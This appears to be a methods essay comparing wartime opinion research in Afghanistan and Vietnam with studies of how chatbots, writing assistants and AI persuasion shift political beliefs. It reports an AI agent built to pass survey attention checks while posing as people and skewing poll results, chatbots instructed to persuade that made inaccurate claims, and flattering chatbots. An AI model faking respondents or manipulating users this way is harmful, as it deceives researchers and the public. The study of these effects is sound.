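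Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used this method in five mainly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan. They needed policies that Afghans already knew about and disagreed on, and that both NATO forces and the Taliban had publicly backed. Their 2011 working paper, *Support for Combattants*, calls finding such policies "no mean feat" because the two were at war. They found four: prison reform, direct elections to district councils, reform of the election commission, and a stronger anti-corruption office.

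For prison reform, the control group heard about "a recent proposal" to build new prisons and train judges. The other groups heard the same words with "by the Taliban" or "by foreign forces" added. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. As a made-up example, if agreement averaged 3.5 in the control group, 3.8 with the Taliban's name and 3.1 with the foreign forces', the Taliban's endorsement would have raised agreement by 0.3 and the foreign forces' would have lowered it by 0.4. These differences show which side people prefer, but they don't convert into a percentage of supporters, which is a disadvantage compared with a list experiment.

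The fieldwork took place in January and February 2011. An Afghan firm recruited local interviewers and negotiated access with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. The indirect questions also helped with access, since the gatekeepers were more willing to accept them than direct ones.

| Feature of the survey | Number |
|---|---|
| Districts | 21, of which NATO rated 9 as Taliban-controlled and 9 as contested |
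| Villages sampled | 204, of which 4 proved inaccessible |
| Men interviewed | 2,754 of 3,097 approached (89%) |
| Interviews checked by observation or call-back | One in four |
| "Don't know" answers to the endorsement questions | 4.5% on average |
| Respondents reporting harm to themselves or family by foreign forces in the past year | 37% |
| Respondents reporting such harm by the Taliban | 33% |

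The survey reached nearly every village on its list despite the danger. A roadside bomb wounded one district manager the day after he had put the last completed questionnaires on a fruit truck to Kabul. The endorsement questions did not entirely remove respondents' fear, and many men refused to answer them in Now Zad, a district in Helmand where NATO was conducting an operation.

The main finding was that men who reported harm by foreign forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more, whereas men who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less, and hardly any of that support went to the foreign forces. A later summary, *Afghan civilians are much more tolerant of harm from the Taliban* (2014), adds evidence, which the three researchers describe as suggestive, that small payments or other help to people harmed by foreign forces seemed to win back much of the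 lost support.

The study randomly assigned the endorsements but not the harm, so it gives good evidence of which side people favoured and weaker evidence of why. Men in areas where foreign troops fought hardest may have already leaned towards the Taliban.

The reports of harm may also depend on people's loyalties. NATO's own records blamed the Taliban for 89% of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010, while the respondents divided the blame almost evenly between the two sides. *Support for Combatants* gives several reasons for the difference, including that the survey counted damaged property, that NATO's records were patchy, and that some villagers blamed foreign troops for Taliban bombs because they thought there would have been no bombs without the troops. People who already disliked the troops would be more likely to reason that way, so part of the link between harm and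 attitudes could come from the effect of attitudes on the harm people reported.

The estimates were imprecise at the local level. If the three versions were equally common, about 918 men heard each one. If the answers also had a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between two versions across the whole sample would have a margin of error of about 0.11 points, or rather more because neighbours tend to think alike. That is precise enough, but the smaller villages had nine respondents each, or about three per version, and the margin there would be nearly 2 points on a scale 4 points wide.

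Lyall and colleagues dealt with this by combining all four policies in a statistical model that estimates each village's support partly from its own answers and partly from those of the surrounding district. This makes the village estimates much steadier, but it also pulls an unusual village's estimate towards those of its neighbours, so the estimate is least reliable for an isolated village that has just changed sides.

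### Asking people how AI has changed them

The best-known survey figure on AI and belief comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, in which 44.5% said they felt more certain after using AI. The index covers more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It also finds that AI was about a third as likely as social media to make people doubt, and concludes that AI is "reinforcing beliefs more powerfully than social media."

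That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The survey compares what people say about chatbots and social media, which they use differently. Somebody who asks a chatbot how a vaccine works and gets a good explanation should feel more certain, but somebody whose chatbot had flattered them into believing a conspiracy theory could give the same survey answer. People also meet hostile strangers on social media, so they may remember being challenged there more vividly.

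Trust is an even less direct measure of influence. The same index finds that 55% of people trust AI chatbots, while about 34% trust the companies that build them. Someone who trusts a chatbot may use it only for recipes, while a sceptic who consults one every day on politics may be influenced considerably.

Respondents to these surveys have little reason to fear reprisal, but embarrassment is still a problem. In the index, 17% consider AI romantic partners acceptable and 11% would personally consider such a relationship. The gap might mean that some people are hiding their own interest, as in Kandahar, or that people tolerate things they don't want for themselves. A list experiment would be a good way to find out.

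People can't report a change they never noticed, and list experiments don't solve this more basic problem. Banko distinguishes between events that others could in principle observe, such as a visit to a clinic, and inner states such as attitudes, which researchers can only infer from what people say. To say whether a belief has changed, a person has to compare two inner states, one of them in the past. In randomised experiments, some people have failed to notice an influence that the researchers could measure.

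The size of the problem is easy to work out. Let *s* be the share of users who really became more certain, *d* the share of them who notice, and *f* the share of everyone else who report the change anyway. The survey will find a share *r* = *sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*, so the true share is *s* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). With *r* at 44.5%:

| Changed users who notice (*d*) | Unchanged users who report a change (*f*) | True share who changed (*s*) |
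|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 43% |
| 60% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% | 20% | 82% |

Nobody knows *d* or *f* for AI, so the survey result is compatible with almost any amount of real change. Repeating the question every few months would help only if both stayed the same. A wave of news stories about chatbots and delusions could easily make people more alert to changes in themselves or more inclined to imagine them, and either change would look like growing AI influence.

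People asked about a long period tend to forget events, while those asked about a short one tend to include events from before it began. Banko suggests tying the question to an event that respondents remember, such as the poppy harvest in Afghanistan. A survey about AI might use "since the last election", although most people have no memorable date for their first encounter with a chatbot.

It is better to ask respondents what they believe at two points in time and let the analyst calculate the change. Respondents then don't have to remember what they used to believe or know what caused the change.

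### AI agents that answer surveys

A newer problem for online surveys is that the respondent may be a machine. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent to test this and described it in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). The agent adopted a person's age, education and background, remembered its earlier answers and wrote in a matching style. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood could also instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

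The study shows that an agent can pass a survey's checks. It doesn't show how many respondents in today's surveys are agents, which is hard to find out because the checks don't detect them. But many online panels pay for each completed survey, so people have a motive to use agents.

Fabricated survey responses are a worse problem with AI agents than with wartime interviewers. An interviewer who invents interviews gets tired and copies answers, which is why looking for duplicates works. An agent can produce a thousand different, internally consistent respondents, so the same check would find nothing wrong. An interviewer can fake only the interviews on his own route, while one person with an agent could enter the same survey many times. A supervisor in Helmand could also return to the village and ask whether anyone had called, but many online panels have no equivalent check.

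Research on AI influence faces a further difficulty because the fake respondents may share the opinions of the models being studied. Suppose people are evenly split on a question, but AI agents give one of the two answers 80% of the time. If agents make up 2% of responses one year and 12% the next, the total for that answer rises from 50.6% to 53.6%. An analyst would see an apparent shift in public opinion towards the chatbots' view, even though no human had changed their mind.

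### Panels of verified people

A panel survey questions the same people each time, whereas most repeated polls draw a new sample. Banko notes that the Asia Foundation drew six-year trends from new samples, even though the districts its interviewers could reach kept changing. A panel removes that source of false trends as long as its members stay in it. It can also detect smaller changes, because comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones cancels out stable differences between people. It also shows whose opinions changed and in which direction.

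To keep out AI agents, the organisers would have to verify that each member is a real person, for instance by recruiting from a list of postal addresses and meeting people in person or on video. A verified person can still use a chatbot to answer the questionnaire. Calling some respondents back, as the Afghan firm did, would help to catch this. So would conducting part of the survey by live interview and comparing those answers with the online ones, though the answers may also differ because people are less candid with an interviewer.

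Panel members drop out, and those who leave may be the ones whose lives have changed most. People who answer questions about chatbots four times a year may start to monitor their own behavior more closely than other people do. In Afghanistan, a panel would also have required a list of names and villages, which could have got people killed if the Taliban had found it. A list of people's political views and chatbot habits is less dangerous but still needs protecting.

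Even an excellent panel measures change without identifying its cause. In September 2009, a poll in Kandahar found that people felt much less safe than they had three months earlier. The reason was fairly obvious, because an explosion a few weeks before had destroyed blocks of houses and killed 43 people. But a headquarters that saw only the number might have blamed its own strategy. The cause is sometimes less clear. When fewer Afghan victims reported crimes to the authorities, the Asia Foundation suggested that people were losing confidence in the government's ways of settling disputes. That may be right, but as Banko points out, the decline in reporting doesn't establish it.

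If a panel member's politics shift in the year after she starts using a chatbot, researchers with enough survey rounds can check whether her views had begun to move beforehand, which would count against the chatbot as the original cause. They would still have trouble ruling out other explanations, such as a new job that gave her both the chatbot and different colleagues.

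## Randomised experiments

Random assignment keeps the effects of a new job or different colleagues from being mistaken for the chatbot's. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, people who have just changed jobs will be about equally common among users and non-users, as will every other kind of person. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the chatbot caused the difference. Researchers have run randomised experiments even during a war.

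### An experiment in 500 Afghan villages

The National Solidarity Programme was Afghanistan's largest development programme. Each village that joined elected a council with equal numbers of men and women. The village then received $200 per household, up to $60,000, for projects the council chose, such as wells, roads or generators. The Afghan government ran the programme with foreign money. American doctrine held that such aid would win people over to the government and weaken the insurgency.

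Ordinary records of aid and violence are a poor test of that idea. Aid will seem to prevent violence if aid workers go where it is safe, and to cause violence if officials send money to troubled districts. Poulter (2026) found that Afghans in districts with more aid thought worse of their government, but the money may have gone to districts where people already disliked the government.

In *Randomized Impact Evaluation of Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013) avoided this problem by choosing at random which villages joined first. In each of ten districts, they sorted 50 villages into 25 similar pairs and used a random number generator to pick one village from each pair to join in 2007. The other had to wait until after the final survey in 2011. *Winning Hearts and Minds?*, an early working paper from the project, reports that they limited spillover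 by having villages within a kilometre of each other either all join or all wait, where possible. Interviewers surveyed the villages before the programme began and again two and four years in, carrying out more than 25,000 household interviews with men and women in total.

By its own counts the programme was a success, with 32,000 councils and nearly 65,000 projects across the country. The experiment's results were more mixed. After two years, when only 18% of the projects in the study were complete, people in the chosen villages had a clearly better opinion of a wide range of officials. After four years, 99% of the projects were complete but most of that goodwill had gone, and only the president and central government officials were still rated slightly higher. Beath and colleagues infer that villagers had responded more to the flow of money and contact with officials than to the finished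 wells and roads.

The project counts also didn't show which projects worked. Wells and generators gave people more clean water and electricity. Transport and irrigation took about half of the programme's national spending, but the researchers found no lasting benefit from either. Men in the chosen villages ended up less satisfied with their local leaders, probably because the new councils existed alongside the traditional ones with no clear division of responsibilities. A headquarters that counted each new council as progress would have missed this dissatisfaction.

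The counts also missed some good effects. More girls went to school and women got more medical care, although the programme rarely paid for schools or clinics.

### Opposite effects in different regions

The early working paper and the 2013 report both found no effect on attacks across the ten districts overall. *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2025) split the same districts by location. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Development programs in war zones* (2025), violence fell and support for the government rose in eight interior districts, and these effects lasted for four years. In two districts near the Pakistani border, the programme increased violence.

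The overall average probably hid this split, just as an average score can hide polarisation within a district. The split may also help explain why goodwill seemed to fade in the 2013 report, which pooled all ten districts.

The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of insurgents in each region. Fighters in the interior were mostly local men who relied on villagers for food, shelter and information, so they suffered when villagers warmed to the government. Many fighters near the border came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan. They did not need the villagers' help, so they could risk angering them by attacking the projects.

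This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves. The experiment randomised which villages got the programme, not which districts were near Pakistan, so anything else the two border districts had in common could be the real reason. *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, an earlier version of the analysis, gave a different explanation, that the programme failed where violence was already high. The three researchers later tested and rejected that explanation, along with others based on ethnicity and opium production.

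The experiment also left out the southern provinces, where the war was at its worst, because they were too dangerous to study. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, ran an experiment there with 2,597 poor young people in and around Kandahar. They randomly assigned participants to receive vocational training, a single payment of $75, both or neither, and measured support with indirect questions, including endorsement experiments.

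Training alone did little. Cash alone sharply raised support for the government, but the gain quickly reversed and left recipients more favourable to the Taliban than they would have been without it. People who got both were still more supportive of the government eight months later, although they were no better off. Whether cash alone seemed to help or harm the government therefore depended on whether researchers measured support in the week after the payment or a few months later.

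### Chatbots told to persuade

AI researchers can recruit thousands of people online and assign each of them to a group at random in seconds. The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

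The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards the position it argued for. Most of the effect seemed to come from facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts. Models told to concentrate on information moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than information. Giving the model personal details about the listener added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people worry about tailored propaganda.

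The models that made the most claims were also less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model's error rate may simply rise as it makes more claims. If so, a developer could make a chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive.

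Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a model or a person.

| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
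| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

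These trials are good evidence of how a chatbot can affect a willing listener when someone has told it to persuade. But most people who ask a chatbot about politics are using one that nobody has told to argue for a side.

### Chatbots that answer ordinary questions

The best test of ordinary use compares chatbots with what people would otherwise have done. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They randomly assigned each person to use a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after doing the research, participants rated true and false statements about all four subjects on a seven-point scale.

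Both groups became better at telling true statements from false ones, by nearly the same amount. In the statistical model, doing the research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that effect by 0.02.

The trial makes a large difference between chatbots and search unlikely, which is useful to know, but it does not quite show that the two were equally good. The plausible range for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about half again as effective. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. They took the fact that their range covered that whole band as support for equivalence, but to show equivalence the range would have to fit inside the band.

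The comparison with search mattered even more for political opinions. People who researched a subject moved towards progressive views on it by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. Without the search group, that shift would have looked like the influence of a left-leaning chatbot.

In further trials with 1,711 people, telling the chatbot to flatter users or argue for one side made no difference to what users learned. The persuasive chatbot took a randomly chosen side, so any shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. The result may therefore not conflict with the large persuasive effects in the other studies.

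A smaller and less visible effect appeared in an experiment on history by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and two colleagues, which Dolan describes in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026). They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two little-known events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read the Wikipedia entries and others read summaries by GPT-4o, all factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (very conservative) to 5 (very liberal).

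Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, a difference equivalent to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. Karell calls the effects modest and expects that accounts of famous events, on which people already have firm views, would have had none.

Dolan presents the difference as a sign of the model's liberal bias. That may be right, but every group he describes read some account of the events, so the result shows only that the two sources had different effects. The result would be the same if GPT-4o had been neutral and Wikipedia had pulled readers to the right.

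### Writing assistants

People can also pick up opinions from an AI while writing with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

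A Cornell University team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci extended this with two experiments on 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). The assistant offered biased suggestions for completing sentences, and participants' attitudes again moved towards its position. Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports a shift of roughly 0.5 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. The persuasive chatbots produced a similar shift, but the writing assistant did so without openly arguing with participants.

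*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a Science News article, reports that attitudes shifted even among people who ignored the AI's suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, offers a possible reason. Writers who see a suggestion stop searching their memory for ideas and start assessing the suggestion instead. Even someone who rejects it has spent time thinking about it and may have lost an idea of their own.

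Most participants in the Cornell experiments did not notice the assistant's bias or the change in their own attitudes, and warnings made no meaningful difference. Self-reports would have missed much of this influence. But the researchers had made the assistant biased on purpose, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to how much ordinary writing tools shift attitudes.

### Comparing AI with public deliberation

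None of these trials shows whether a change of opinion is a good one. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard that doesn't require agreement on the right answer. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens votes, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then votes again. If chatbots move people's opinions in the same directions, their influence is at least similar to that of a process many people consider fair.

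In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, which had no instructions to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, opinion in the policy group tended to shift in the same direction as in four earlier deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern.

The deliberative polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but conversations with chatbots left it almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that flattery explains the difference, because a chatbot is more likely to agree with its user than a stranger from the other party is, but they did not test this. The spread of opinion grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, but the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group.

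The standard has weaknesses, which Hewitt and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Someone has to choose the briefing material, old polls go out of date, and a chatbot might disagree with a deliberative poll because the chatbot has better information. They also advise developers not to train models to match the polls. Even so, the standard is more informative than a measure that counts every change of mind as harm.

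The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although users rated the conversations quite differently. If that holds more widely, rival products may all be shifting their users' opinions in the same direction.

### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these researchers measured opinions just after the conversation or the reading. Hackenburg's two teams also went back to people later.

| Exposure | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
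|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o (2025 study) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Conversation with AI (2026 study) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader (2026 study) | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Fundraising by AI (2026 study) | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

In the longer follow-up, 2,782 people rated the same issues again in September 2026. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3, so between 3% and 26% of the original effect may have lasted.

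This is a steep decline, similar to the fading of goodwill in the Afghan villages. But 15 minutes of typing still had a detectable effect most of a year later. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this persistence makes it hard to dismiss the original result as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

### From one conversation to a population

A shift of 13 points in an experiment does not mean that AI will move a country by 13 points. A simple estimate of the change in average opinion is

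effect = reach × share exposed on the topic × shift per exposure × share retained.

Reach is the share of the population that uses the AI. The next term is the share of those users who encounter the topic.

Luettgau and colleagues' survey of 2,499 eligible voters after the 2024 British election supplies real values for the first two terms. About 41% of respondents used chatbots, and 32% of those had used them for political information. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these people had one exposure that moved their opinion by 2.5 points, as the history summaries did, and that 14% of the effect lasted. The average opinion of the electorate would move by 0.41 × 0.32 × 2.5 × 0.14, or about 0.05 points out of 100. This estimate is generous because it assumes that everyone asked about the same issue and moved in the same direction.

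The "low" and "high" inputs below are invented, but it would be hard to rule either set out.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 41% | 90% |
| Share exposed on the topic | 5% | 32% | 60% |
| Shift per exposure (points) | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Share retained | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| **Effect on average opinion (points)** | **0.0005** | **0.05** | **2.2** |

The high estimate is more than 4,000 times the low one because multiplying the four inputs also multiplies their uncertainties. Anyone who quotes a single number for AI's effect on public opinion has chosen a value for each input, and readers should ask what those values were.

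Ordinary polling could miss even an effect as large as the high estimate. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the change between two polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

### Small pushes that add up

The formula covers a single exposure, but people use chatbots every week. Suppose AI shifts someone's opinion by 0.1 point each week, always in the same direction, and 95% of the accumulated shift remains a week later. The total shift is 0.1 point after the first week and 0.095 + 0.1 = 0.195 after the second. It keeps growing until the weekly loss, 5% of the total, equals the weekly gain of 0.1, so it settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2 points. In general, if AI adds a shift of *p* each week and a share *r* of the total remains a week later, the total settles at *p* ÷ (1 − *r*).

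An average push of 0.1 a week is small. Someone would receive it by reading one account every 25 weeks that had the same effect as those history summaries. The final result depends almost entirely on retention.

| Retained each week | Left of one push after a month | Left of one push after ten months | Total shift after a year (points) | Total shift in the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
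| 90% | 63% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 80% | 11% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 96% | 65% | 4.1 | 10.0 |

No single weekly retention rate fits both follow-ups. A rate of 80% matches the 2025 study, in which about 40% of the effect remained after a month, but would leave almost nothing after ten months. A rate of 95% comes close to the 14% that remained in the 2026 study but would leave far too much after one month. The studies used different models and participants, which may explain some of the difference. It is also likely that most of a new opinion fades within weeks while a small part lasts much longer.

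If 14% of each push never faded, the lasting part would grow by 0.73 points a year with no ceiling, reaching about 3.6 points after five years. The plausible range for that share is 3% to 26%, which would give 0.8 to 6.8 points after five years. These figures are upper limits for the lasting part, because a follow-up at ten months cannot show whether the remaining effect is permanent or only slow to fade.

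All of this assumes that the fiftieth exposure has as much effect as the first. It may not, since people get used to an argument, and a chatbot's slant on one question may offset its slant on another. Repetition could also make people more receptive. Karell thinks small effects might accumulate but says this needs further research. Hackenburg and colleagues also list repeated conversations for future work. A trial that exposed people every week for a year, then measured the effect's decline after exposure stopped, would be more useful now than another measurement of a single conversation.

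### The dispute over mass persuasion

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that changing public opinion durably and on a large scale will remain difficult. On this view, AI mainly reinforces existing habits, and its larger political effects come from making propaganda and surveillance cheaper for groups with few resources and from letting governments that control AI development build their own narratives into it.

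The researchers who measured the largest effects accept much of this. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. Their participants were paid, and few people otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes talking to an AI that is trying to persuade them. Metaxa and Engler cite an estimate that LLMs account for 2.9% of time spent online, and only part of that can be about politics. Rival campaigns would also have similar models, so some of their efforts should cancel out.

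One reply is that people can be exposed without seeking out a political conversation. Writing assistants make suggestions to people who are just trying to finish an email, and search engines put AI summaries above the links. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text, and that such text is already common in politics, law and universities. Even people who never use a chatbot read what others wrote with one, so reach could approach 100%. If the leading models all lean the same way, as Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest, the effects of everyday exposure are also less likely to cancel out than those of rival campaigns.

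This answers the sceptics' doubts about reach, but not about the size of each shift. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message that AI wrote to persuade moved readers by about 7 points, so text can work without a conversation. A colleague's email that AI has tidied up is a much weaker stimulus and may well have no effect. The sceptics are probably right about single conversations, whose effects mostly disappear within months. Their case is less secure for years of exposure, because trials haven't tested that yet.

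Spillover also makes trials less informative. Suppose AI moves its users' opinions by 3 points and everyone else's by 2. A trial comparing the two groups would measure an effect of 1 point, but if half the population were users, average opinion would have moved by 2.5 points.

Beath and colleagues reduced this problem by treating neighbouring villages alike, but they warned that their comparison could still miss any effect on security across a wider area. AI researchers could similarly randomise whole schools or workplaces. That would capture spillover between classmates and colleagues, but the treatment and control groups would still read the same newspapers and see the same search results.

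## Natural experiments and traces in published text

Trials of AI persuasion have mostly tested paid volunteers over minutes or months. Companies and governments unintentionally create much larger comparisons, as when a product reaches one country before another or a regulator bans it overnight. In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is exposed, so researchers can estimate the effect of exposure from data collected for another purpose. The Hamlet Evaluation System accidentally produced one of the best wartime examples.

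### Bombing and a rounding rule

American planners in Vietnam used hamlets' security grades, among other information, to decide where to send air strikes. As with aid in Afghanistan, simply comparing places that were bombed with places that weren't would be misleading, because planners may have bombed where the insurgency was already growing. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) used the arithmetic of the revised grading system to make a better comparison.

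A computer turned most of the advisers' 169 answers about each hamlet into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined the rounded scores into one overall grade. In a simplified version with only two scores, a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49, rounded to 5 and 4, gets a B, while a hamlet with 4.7 and 4.50, rounded to 5 and 5, gets an A. Planners saw only the grade, so they couldn't tell that the two hamlets were practically identical.

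In the following quarter, the share of months with strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, compared with an average of 28%. A gap of 4.4 points lasted until the Americans withdrew, because bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made more bombing likely.

Dividing the jump in an outcome at the threshold by the jump in bombing gives the effect of bombing. The published estimate for village guerrilla squads implies that hamlets just below a threshold were about 4.5 percentage points more likely to have a squad. Dividing this by the 4.4-point jump in bombing gives an effect of roughly 1.03 points per point of bombing. The average hamlet was bombed in 26% of months, so going from no bombing to the average raises the chance of a squad by 1.03 × 26, or about 27 points.

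| Outcome | Effect of average bombing compared with none (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Village guerrilla squad present | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Access to a primary school | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The threshold changed bombing by only 4.4 points, so the table scales up the observed difference about sixfold. The published standard error implies a plausible range of about 5 to 49 points for guerrilla squads. The results also apply only to hamlets that were bombed because of their grade. Planners would have bombed a known enemy headquarters whatever its grade, so the comparison cannot show what those strikes achieved.

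### What the comparison assumes

The method works only if the grade affected bombing, which it clearly did, and if hamlets on either side of a threshold were otherwise alike. Dell and Querubin found that these hamlets had similar levels of violence, schooling and government before the grading. Advisers could hardly have deliberately moved a hamlet across a threshold, because the scoring tables were classified and nobody in the field saw the unrounded scores.

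The hardest assumption to check is that the grade affected hamlets only through bombing. If officials had also withdrawn teachers from hamlets that dropped to a B, their absence would look like an effect of bombing. Dell and Querubin looked for differences in ground operations, naval attacks, local militias and development teams in the next quarter and found none. They also checked 1969, when the computer calculated grades during a trial period but staff did not distribute them. Hamlets just below a threshold received no extra bombing that year.

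Many of the outcomes came from the same advisers' reports as the grades, so an adviser who wanted to justify a strike could have exaggerated enemy activity after it. Military records and the villagers' survey answers showed similar patterns, which makes exaggeration a less likely explanation.

### The records behind the grades

Dell and Querubin needed the advisers' original answers and the tables that turned them into scores, because the letter grades alone do not show which B hamlets had almost earned an A. The answers survived on computer tapes that would probably have been destroyed if lawyers had not subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM. The scoring tables turned up among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington. With both, the researchers could recalculate the unrounded scores, which the military had never saved, and confirm that the scores reproduced every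 published grade.

If an AI company kept only a monthly rating of its chatbot's political balance, future researchers would be as limited as someone who has only the letter grades. They would also need the questions, the scoring rule, a record of which users received each version and why, and the chatbot's answers, which nobody could recreate afterwards.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so researchers have a clear date but no obvious comparison group of people it could not reach. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compares September through February of 2022–23 with the same months of 2021–22, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum.

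Each comment received a score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress had used its phrases in 2021. Suppose conservative users' average score rose from 0.010 to 0.014 after November 2022, and from 0.010 to 0.011 after November 2021. The difference-in-differences method treats the 2021 rise of 0.001 as the usual seasonal change and subtracts it from the 2022 rise of 0.004, which leaves 0.003 as the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

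The actual estimate was also about 0.003, with conservatives' comments becoming more conservative and liberals' more liberal by similar amounts. That is tiny on a scale two points wide, but Wang and colleagues calculate that it would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, which is possible if most comments score close to zero. Comments also became slightly less toxic and hostile.

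Much else happened that winter, including the US midterm elections on 8 November and a congressional committee's recommendation on 19 December that Donald Trump face criminal charges. Neither had an equivalent the previous year. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared a year, six months or three weeks earlier, and found no increase in polarisation at those dates. These tests count against the midterms as the cause, but testing earlier dates cannot rule out an event in December. A forum might also become more civil because an election campaign had ended.

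The evidence that ChatGPT wrote the comments is weaker still. Wang and colleagues could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they ran a detector and labelled the 30% of comments that it rated least human as LLM-assisted. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three of the four periods in the comparison came before ChatGPT's release. People must therefore have written many of the labelled comments. The labelled replies tended to match the politics of what they were answering. A flattering chatbot could produce this pattern, but some replies may be long, fluent comments from people who agreed.

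### Bans and outages

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, using activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. Less experienced developers in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two working days of the ban. Experienced developers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work.

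An earlier version of the research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had reported a sizeable but short-lived fall in output. Such a large change in the main finding shows how little researchers can conclude from a brief ban. Easter left only four working days to study, many Italians could bypass the ban with a virtual private network, and rival chatbots and GitHub's own coding assistant still worked.

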